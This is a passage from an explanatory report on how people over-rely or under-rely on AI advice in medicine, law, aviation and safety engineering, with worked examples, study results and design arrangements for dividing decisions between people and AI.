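| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

On these figures, people playing for money lost about 3 cents each over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. They would have done better to decline every question. When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 28% without AI to 11% with it, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

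Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.3, and declined more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to encourage declining when AI was available, but none of the three experiments testing this prediction supported it.

In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without money at stake, people who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw no AI answer. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

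People were also much more confident with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, they rated theirs at about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake, and at 38 and 74 when money was at stake.

The researchers selected questions that the AI would get wrong, so these experiments do not measure the net effect of using AI. With a reliable AI, a drop in "I don't know" answers would mostly be good. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right.

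The reason people declined less often is also uncertain. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people may simply have believed the AI and so thought they knew the answer. The confidence ratings fit this simpler explanation, under which the drop in declining would be another result of accepting wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust in the AI as one of several possible mechanisms and do not decide among them.

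A test that forces everyone to answer can't show whether AI advice leads people to decide when they should hold back. A designer could count how often people decline, refer a case or ask for more information, both with the AI and without it. If they do so less often with the AI, and the number of right decisions doesn't rise to match, that is a warning sign. It helps to include some cases that nobody could settle with the information given, since any confident answer to those is a mistake.

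### Counting agreement as confirmation

A second opinion is valuable when it rests on different evidence. If an AI read the same scan as the doctor and noticed the same shadow, its agreement adds much less than it seems to. Treating two related pieces of evidence as if they were independent is called correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as verification of her wrong diagnosis.

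Correlation neglect can also reverse a correct decision. Suppose a doctor thinks pneumonia and heart failure are equally likely before seeing any evidence. The X-ray favours pneumonia by three to one, while her physical exam favours heart failure by four to one. Together they favour heart failure by four to three. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then reports odds of three to one for pneumonia. Its report adds no new evidence, so her odds should stay the same. If she counts it as new evidence, the odds become nine to four for pneumonia, and she treats pneumonia instead of heart failure.

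Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this into a general model. The person and the AI each hold a set of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap decides according to:

total evidence = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Evidence for one answer counts as positive and evidence for the other as negative. A trust of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value. This person does not adjust the weights as the overlap grows, as a fully rational person would.

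In the model, a person can do worse with the AI than alone if the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's clues she already has, is greater than 1 minus half her trust. At full trust, that threshold is one half. The AI must also be fairly weak, because a stronger AI brings enough new information to make up for the double-counting. At full trust and 90% overlap, for example, the AI hurts her accuracy if its evidence is less than 80% as informative as hers. Below that point, improving the AI can at first make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

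The loss in accuracy is small, however. By the model's formula, a doctor who is right 76% of the time alone would be right about 75% of the time if she fully trusted an AI that is right 65% of the time and has a 90% overlap with her. Double-counting may do more damage by making her overconfident than by making her less accurate, since a doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may cancel a test that would have corrected it.

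Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. The AI raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, so there was no overall harm to explain. They could also rule out complete correlation neglect, but they could not determine from the data how well people allowed for the overlap.

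The failure was unlikely to appear in these data in any case. Participants gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight that a rational person would. At that level of trust, the overlap would have to exceed about 86% before a person who ignored the overlap could be worse off with the AI than without it. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at 7% for one AI model and 13% for the other. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

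Better evidence that people make this mistake comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions. They also gave the AI too little weight, which would partly offset the double-counting. So correlation neglect seems to be real, but the claim that it makes people less accurate than they would be without the AI rests mainly on theory.

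A designer can check whether a person and an AI tend to make the same mistakes by counting the cases both get wrong. In the earlier example of 100 moles, the doctor was wrong in 30 cases and the AI in 20. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about six cases, but both were wrong in ten. When they agreed, they were right 86% of the time, instead of the 90% expected if their errors were unrelated. If the doctor's confidence after agreement is well above 86%, she is treating the agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

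### Treating a recommendation as a default

People sometimes follow advice they think is wrong because it protects them from blame. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation will have to justify her decision if the defendant commits another crime. If she follows the recommendation and the outcome is bad, she can defend her decision by citing the algorithm.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how a recommendation can change what people want, whereas most theories of advice assume it changes only what they believe. In the model, the recommendation sets a default that people are reluctant to overrule. One possible reason is institutional, such as the risk of an audit or public criticism. Another is psychological, since people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains, and a mistake may hurt more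 when the recommended option would have avoided it.

The model compares a safe choice, such as jailing a defendant, with a risky one, such as releasing him. Suppose the judge regards releasing someone who goes on to offend as four times as bad as jailing someone who would not have. She should then release anyone whose risk of offending is at most:

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and a mistaken release against its advice would cost the judge personally another five units. Her limit becomes:

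1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

A defendant with a 15% risk now goes to jail, although the judge would release him if she considered only how bad she thinks each of the two errors is. The 15% already includes whatever she learned from the recommendation, so she has not misjudged the evidence. Jailing him is also reasonable from her point of view, given the penalty she faces.

The same thing can happen in the other direction if she fears being too strict when the recommendation is to release. That fear is probably weaker, because a mistaken release makes the news, while nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

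Information that the judge has and the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answered questions in court, then has less influence on the decision, even though using such information is much of the reason for having a judge.

All of this is theory, though McLaughlin and Spiess cite a study by Albright of actual bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. There is also a reasonable argument for discouraging overrides. If people tend to ignore good advice, some pressure to follow it could improve their decisions on average. But the pressure is just as strong when the person has good grounds to disagree, and the human is there for those cases.

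A designer could look for this failure by asking people for a private estimate of the risk before they make the official decision. Suppose a judge privately puts a defendant's risk at 15% and releases similar defendants when there is no recommendation, but jails this one when the algorithm recommends jail. The judge is then avoiding the consequences of overruling the algorithm. It is weaker evidence if judges often overrule "release" but almost never overrule "jail", because they may be afraid of blame, or the algorithm may just be better at recognising dangerous defendants.

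### Rejecting good advice after an error

The opposite failure is to give up on advice that is still worth having. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this algorithm aversion. One explanation is that people excuse a person's mistake as bad luck but expect a machine to be consistent, so a single error makes it look broken.

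Whether it is irrational to abandon an AI after a mistake depends on what people knew about it before. If an AI has been right in 95 cases out of 100, one more mistake lowers its record to about 94%, which is no reason to abandon it. For someone who has used it only twice, one mistake is a lot of information. The kind of mistake also matters. If a legal chatbot invents a court case, the same fault may affect many of its other answers.

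Newer experiments give mixed evidence on whether seeing an AI make errors puts people off its advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, so they could discover that the chatbot had misled them. They rejected more of the wrong advice than people who got no feedback, and they followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% of the time against 87.6%. A general aversion to the chatbot would have led them to reject more of its right advice too. But these rates count only the puzzles on which people opened the chat. Some people may have stopped opening it after an error, and their later puzzles would not be counted.

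People also reject good advice when they haven't seen the AI make an error. In the ChatBench data, participants followed GPT-4o 70% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so people's own judgment mostly made the answers less accurate.

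When the AI was Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than people did. Kong and colleagues think this is because people could read and judge the AI's reasoning, which the rule could not do. Scepticism that looks like stubbornness when the AI is strong may therefore be useful when it is weak.

Some resistance to AI advice has little to do with its accuracy. The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* describes research from the MIT Sloan School of Management, which found that people often prefer human decisions even where AI performs better. The researchers think people's preferences depend on both how capable they consider the AI and whether the decision seems to call for personal treatment.

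A designer can detect algorithm aversion by comparing how often people accept correct advice just before and just after they notice the AI make an error. A drop across all kinds of cases suggests aversion, whereas a drop only in cases like the one the AI got wrong suggests that people have learned from the error. Recording how often people consult the AI also helps, because acceptance rates don't include people who have stopped using it.

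### What makes these failures worse

In the best experiment on time pressure covered here, a time limit surprisingly did not make people accept more wrong advice from a chatbot. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let 257 others take as long as they liked. On a puzzle with no chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot, acceptance of wrong advice was 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it. Acceptance of right advice fell from 80.3% to 67.4%, but the difference between this drop and the change for wrong advice was not statistically reliable.

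Rushed professionals may still be at risk. Participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. But in a busy hospital the recommendation is often already on the screen, so accepting it is the quickest thing to do. Van Zyl cites reviews that found automation bias to be more common under time pressure.

A heavy workload also leads to overreliance because checking advice takes attention. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. A pharmacist who checks one alert carefully may not check the fortieth while the phone is ringing. So a designer who tests a system on people with nothing else to do will probably underestimate overreliance.

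The effect of task difficulty is less clear. Shaw and Nave expect people to surrender more readily on complex tasks and on subjects they know little about, but none of their experiments varied the difficulty. Wrong advice is harder to recognise on harder tasks, but more people would have got those tasks wrong anyway, so following it changes fewer outcomes. Wrong advice may cause the most counterfactual harm on moderately difficult tasks, which people would usually get right alone but are unsure about.

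People check an AI's advice less when it has a good record, which is reasonable up to a point. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice when they consulted the chatbot. Checking less becomes dangerous when the AI is used on an unfamiliar kind of case, because people may keep trusting it out of habit even though its record no longer applies. A good record also makes overruling the AI harder to defend, so it could make people more likely to accept a default recommendation.

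Overreliance also depends on what people are held accountable for. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, penalizing people for being wrong when they go against the recommendation increases overreliance. A hospital that investigates bad outcomes only when the doctor overruled the AI therefore encourages doctors to accept the AI's mistakes. It could instead investigate a sample of all bad outcomes, including those in which the doctor followed the advice.

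### Whether expertise protects people

Expertise does not reliably protect people from following wrong advice, though it should help them recognise it. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and novices, and van Zyl reports that recent reviews reach the same conclusion. The physicians followed a language model's wrong advice despite their medical training, and the radiologists double-counted evidence when reading the kind of images they read for a living.

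General reasoning ability does not reliably protect people from wrong advice either. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong advice. In the second, scores did not predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

Experts can also rely too little on AI advice. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. In a 2019 paper on what they called algorithm appreciation, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this made them less accurate. So designers cannot assume that specialists need only a warning against overreliance. They have to measure the two reliance rates with the people who will use the system, on the kinds of cases those people will see.

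### AI advice and equally wrong human advice

Some of these failures might occur with any adviser, but Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants deferred to AI far more than people usually defer to one another. In the older research they cite, people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's, although moving further would have made them more accurate.

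This comparison is suggestive but not very fair. In much of the older research, people had already formed their own estimate and could move part of the way towards the adviser's. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask for a first answer, and many of their participants probably had no view on what pet a character had in an obscure film, so a confident friend might have persuaded them just as easily.

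The ChatBench participants, who answered on their own before using the AI, gave its advice about 28% of the weight it deserved. That looks more like the caution people show towards human advisers, although the two measures are not the same. Answering first may explain much of why they were more cautious than Shaw and Nave's participants, who could go straight to the chatbot.

Logg and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving people the same advice, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or a person. Lay people gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as an algorithm's. However, these experiments were not designed to test wrong advice, and they predate today's chatbots. A proper test would show participants identically worded wrong answers from either an AI or a named human expert, and let participants decline to answer. Until someone runs that test, it is plausible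 but unproven that people follow wrong advice more when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a person.

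## Choosing what the AI does and what the person does

People who answer before they see an AI's advice seem to treat it more cautiously than people who can go straight to the chatbot. A designer can therefore change how people use advice without changing the AI, by changing who does what and in which order. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) found 17 recurring arrangements in 113 papers on decisions made with language models. The table lists six simpler ones, and many real systems combine several of them.

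| Arrangement | Safer when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends first | The AI is clearly more accurate and time is short | The person checks the AI's answer and doesn't look for others |
| The person decides first and the AI gives a second opinion | The person is competent alone and has time | The person can't tell which of the AI's comments are useful |
| The AI stays silent unless it detects a likely error | Most decisions are routine and attention is scarce | The person takes silence for approval |
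| The AI supplies information but no recommendation | The person knows things the AI doesn't | The AI's choice of what to highlight steers the decision anyway |
| The AI hands hard cases to the person | The AI can tell which cases are hard, and they can wait | Nobody looks at the AI's confident mistakes |
| The AI decides alone | The AI is better on the same kind of case, or a person would be too slow | Nobody notices when the AI starts to fail |

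In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were more accurate than it was, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved chatbots, and hardly any gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job.

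### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a safety inspector misses 20% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI misses 40%. The AI is the worse inspector, but it could still be useful as a second check. The share of hazards that gets past both is:

missed by both = AI's miss rate × person's miss rate on the hazards the AI missed

If the AI and the inspector miss hazards independently, she misses 20% of the hazards the AI misses, the same rate as for any others. If she also acts on everything the AI flags, 8% of hazards (40% × 20%) go uncaught.

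Now suppose she searches less carefully where the AI has flagged nothing, and so misses half of what it missed. Together they miss 40% × 50% = 20%, the same share she would have missed with no AI, so using the AI no longer improves safety. If she searches any less carefully than this, the laboratory is more dangerous with the AI than without it.

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses the first calculation, with the same error rates, to argue that an AI shouldn't be called unsafe because it scores below 70% on a test of laboratory hazards. A mediocre checker can be valuable, but the 8% is correct only if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Radpour accepts that they would be related if the person deferred uncritically to the AI, but assumes that they are largely unrelated when the AI only advises.

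Radpour's example of a tired worker on a night shift is more persuasive. The worker misses half of the hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 15% get past both. Even if the worker stopped looking and only acted on the AI's flags, 30% would get through, which is fewer than the 50% he misses alone. As long as people act on every flag, adding the AI can increase the number of missed hazards only if it misses more than the person does alone.

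In practice, people dismiss some flags. In the first example, the inspector misses 20 of every 100 hazards, and the AI would flag 12 of those 20. If she dismisses three of the 12 as false alarms, the share of hazards missed rises from 8% to 11%. Making the AI more sensitive may not help, because it would also raise more false alarms, giving her more reason to dismiss the true ones.

### Who goes first

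If the inspector finishes her own search before she sees the AI's results, the AI's failure to flag something can't make her search less carefully. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this for safety engineers, who list the ways a machine could hurt someone. The "competence shadow" is the way an AI's existing output narrows people's thinking. In the worked example, an engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%.

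Four things limit what the engineer adds if she starts from the AI's list. The list frames the problem, so only 80% of the possible hazards stay within her view. Checking the AI's entries takes 70% of her effort and leaves 30% for finding new ones. She keeps only 70% of the hazards she finds that the AI didn't list, because she doubts herself. Her manager has also seen how fast the AI works and cuts her time to 60%. Siddique multiplies the four:

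0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

She therefore works at a tenth of her usual ability on the hazards the AI missed, and finds about 9% of them instead of 85%. The final list contains 68% of all hazards, far fewer than she would have found without the AI. If she makes her own list first and then asks the AI what is missing, the final list in the model contains 90%.

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. The 88% for people and an AI who work separately and then pool their results assumes three engineers, while the 68% assumes one. Three engineers reviewing the AI's list would reach 73%. Siddique also states that starting from the AI's list does no harm once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives 84%.

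How the model treats time matters most. Siddique says time pressure also affects an engineer who goes first, but the 90% figure doesn't include this effect. If her time is cut to the same 60%, the figure falls to 67%, no better than starting from the AI's list. In this model, going first protects an engineer's judgement only if she keeps the time to use it, so a company that adopts the safer order and then shortens the schedule loses the benefit.

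Direct evidence on whether the AI or the person should answer first is less dramatic. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, tested both orders with 70 clinicians diagnosing written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%, those who gave their own first 82%, and those with conventional resources 75%. The difference between the two orders was too small to rule out chance. In both, the AI wrote a comparison of the two opinions, which may have mattered more than who went first. The arrest-prediction experiment that Guo's team reanalysed also gave mixed results for having the person answer first.

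A second opinion also does little for someone who can't judge it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the person-first order at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. A doctor independently examined each patient, provided the actual treatment, and later rated both versions of the plan. For 491 patients, the doctor did not know which version was which.

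The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's choice as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

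The AI knew only what the health worker had written down, which was part of the problem. If she never asked about a symptom, the AI reasoned from the same incomplete information, so its opinion was less independent than it looked. When the researchers also gave the AI the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The workers would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a doctor, so they may have found the advice unusually hard to judge. But people most often propose such tools for this kind of staff.

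### Alerts only for likely errors

A second opinion on every decision takes time, and people stop asking for it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, saw this with AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to review clinicians' notes. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Since January 2025 the tool has run in the background, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means it has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which she must acknowledge before continuing but can still overrule.

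Penda put a lot of work into the timing and sensitivity of the alerts. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes filling in a part of the record. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians could not have filled without greatly changing how they worked. Penda made the check more lenient about these gaps so that clinicians would not learn to ignore the alerts.

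*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI funded the study and its employees helped to write it. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

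Installing the tool was not enough to reduce unresolved red alerts. It also ran invisibly for the comparison group's clinicians, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, which suggests that the clinicians who could see the alerts often didn't act on them. Penda then coached these clinicians and showed each how they compared with their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

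The green tick looks like a weak point. Raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those that ended with one for treatment. For the choice of tests, the error rate was around 30% whatever the colour. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but a clinician who reads it as approval may stop looking for errors. The study did not test whether this happened. A neutral sign that the check has finished would end the waiting without implying that the plan is right.

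Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician, Njeri, who says the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases can be real but too rare to change the average result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

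After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. The trial found no reliable benefit to patients and no sign of harm, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Epocrates, a medical reference service, estimates that detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients.

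The clinicians with the tool did write better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate, but antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure were no better. In the Nigerian results, too, reviewers preferred the notes, but measures closer to the patient barely changed. Clinicians who use a tool that checks their notes may partly be learning to write notes that pass the check.

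Underreliance may also have limited the benefit. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected the rest. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

### Information without a recommendation

An AI can also help with the steps that lead to a decision and leave the decision to the person. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that guides pathologists to the parts of a slide that may contain a tumour, without giving its own verdict. Its designers set it to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the slide has no tumour. Another proposed design, for sepsis, suggests which laboratory test would most reduce the doctor's uncertainty.

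Zhang's team tested this approach with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose where to land when they could not reach their destination, and each used one of four versions of a support system. The first recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. The second marked possible problems, such as a strong crosswind, at nearby airports throughout the flight, but recommended nothing. The third combined these hints with recommendations, and the fourth only displayed the facts in a table.

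In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport closed. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other planes that would be heading there. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Facts only, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
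| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later summary of this work, says that continuous hints led to less overreliance. That is too strong, since a difference between six and four pilots could easily be due to chance with eight in each group. The experiment supports the claim that a recommendation can stop experts from thinking of something the system left out, but it is still unclear whether hints are safer.

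The hints also introduced a bias. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, and pilots found the colour hard to ignore even when they thought the runway was perfectly usable. One said this was partly why he considered Hanover. Choosing what to highlight is a mild form of recommending, much as a prediction set steers people by leaving options out.

The version without AI did best on this measure. Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit of the system was having so much information in one place, and a plain table can provide that. But in an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided about 85 to 120 seconds sooner on average than pilots with the plain table. In a medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, although this result was borderline. Many of the pilots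 with both had already used the hints to plan for such an emergency, and the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

This suggests a compromise. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) recommends supporting the person's reasoning from the start and bringing in any recommendation towards the end. For the nurse who is thinking of leaving her job, a chatbot could first work out how long her savings would last and ask what she would miss, then offer a view on whether to resign only if she still wanted one.

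### Handing over the hard cases

Some systems let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and pass the others to a person. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 of 100 cases and gets 76 of them right, but would get only 12 of the other 20 right. A specialist would get 15 of those 20 right, so handing them over raises the number of correct decisions from 88 to 91. But no one checks the 80 cases the AI decides, so its four mistakes among them go through.

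A large Swedish trial tested a cautious way to divide breast screening between AI and radiologists. Normally, two radiologists in Sweden read every mammogram. In the trial, which Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, an AI scored the scans for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Among 80,033 women, screening with the AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 under the normal procedure, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The full results in 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with the AI. Because at least one radiologist still read every scan, the trial does not show that the low-risk scans did not need a radiologist.

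A second reader can review a mammogram later, but pilots must take over immediately when an autopilot disconnects. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, now flying by hand at night over the Atlantic, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. People who take over only when automation fails must handle the hardest situations with little preparation, and they may be out of practice because the automation does the routine work. They need time, the facts of the case so far and a clear account of what the AI could not resolve.

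Handing over a case also requires someone to receive it. A chatbot that tells a user to see a doctor has not handed the case over, because no doctor knows about it. An actual referral would have sent Bowen Wan's question to her neurologist, or at least paused the chatbot's part in the decision until she had spoken to him.

### Whether to keep a person in the loop

When a person reviews the work of an AI that is more accurate than they are, they can make its decisions worse. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In Everett's trial, the AI alone scored 90%, higher than both groups of clinicians who used it, though the difference could have been due to chance.

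To improve on a good AI, a reviewer has to be very selective about when she overrules it. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If a reviewer corrects six of its ten mistakes but also overrules nine of its 90 right answers, the total falls to 87. If the AI is right in 98 cases, a reviewer who corrects both mistakes but overrules three right answers still lowers the total, to 97. The health workers in Kano could barely tell helpful advice from unhelpful, and the clinicians in Nairobi resisted many sound alerts, so neither group looks likely to be selective enough.

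A person may also be too slow to act. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars that only warned the driver of a collision had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither warnings nor automatic braking, while cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. This is good evidence for letting a machine act alone, but it covers only one narrow action that takes a fraction of a second.

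The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018 a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of watching. Similarly, having a doctor approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day may give a hospital somebody to blame while doing very little to protect patients.

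These are serious arguments, but the accuracy figures come mostly from written cases in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient and notice what the patient leaves out, and the Nigerian study shows how much information can be lost at that stage. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how severe the mistakes are or whether many happen at once. One model used in a thousand clinics can make the same mistake in all of them on the same day, whereas doctors make different mistakes from one another.

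A person who adds nothing by approving each decision might still do useful work by auditing a sample, hearing appeals from affected people and switching the system off when its results get worse. Replacing the reviewer with an auditor is consistent with most of the accuracy argument and still leaves a person able to notice a failure.

The argument about blame is a good argument against appointing overseers who have no power. It is fair to hold a reviewer partly responsible for the result if she has the time, information and authority to overrule the AI. If the organisation won't give her these, it would be more honest to say that the AI decides and to hold the organisation responsible, where the law allows that.

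Letting the AI decide alone seems reasonable for narrow, frequent decisions with quick feedback, where people can compare its results with and without a human reviewer. It is much harder to defend for a decision like stopping a seizure medicine, where the AI has only what the user has typed and a mistake can kill someone before anyone notices it.

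## Setting what the AI says and when it should hold back

A chatbot that leaves the final choice to the user still shapes that choice by how it replies. Its maker influences whether it asks a question before answering, how sure it sounds and how readily it agrees, partly through training and partly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

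### Whether to answer, ask or abstain

People rarely mention everything that good advice depends on. The AI can answer anyway, or it can abstain by asking a question, saying that it doesn't know or referring the person elsewhere. When the woman with cancer mistakenly wrote "both medicines", the AI could have asked which ones she meant, and she would have needed only a few seconds to reply.

Suppose an AI that answers immediately is wrong 10% of the time. A question costs the user 2 units of time and annoyance, and cuts the error rate to 2%. If an error costs 100 units, answering now has an expected loss of 10, while asking first has an expected loss of 4 (2 for the question plus 2% of 100). The AI should ask. If an error costs only 10 units, asking raises the expected loss from 1 to 2.2, so the AI should answer. A question is worth asking when:

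cost of the question < reduction in the error rate × cost of an error

With these numbers, that means whenever the loss from an error exceeds 25 units. The AI could also refer the user to a professional, which carries a loss of 5 units and cuts the error rate to 1%.

| Expected loss | Error costs 10 | Error costs 100 | Error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ask one question first | 2.2 | 4 | 22 |
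| Refer to a professional | 5.1 | 6 | 15 |

Referral becomes the best option once the loss from an error exceeds 300 units. The same rule limits the number of questions. If an error means a loss of 100 units and a second question would cut the error rate only from 2% to 1.5%, asking it would reduce the expected loss from errors by half a unit but add 2 units for the question itself, so it is not worth asking.

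Language models tend to answer when they should not. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for premature closure. They removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice medical questions, mixed these with about as many intact questions, and told the models they could abstain. They also used 191 queries that doctors designed to push a model into an unsafe answer, and 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health queries with scoring criteria written by doctors.

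They ran each test with an ordinary system prompt and again with an added safety instruction. The table shows how often each model committed itself prematurely, first without the instruction and then with it. The first column covers only questions based on American licensing exams, but the results for questions from African medical schools were similar.

| Model | No right option | Health conversations | Queries designed to mislead |
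|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
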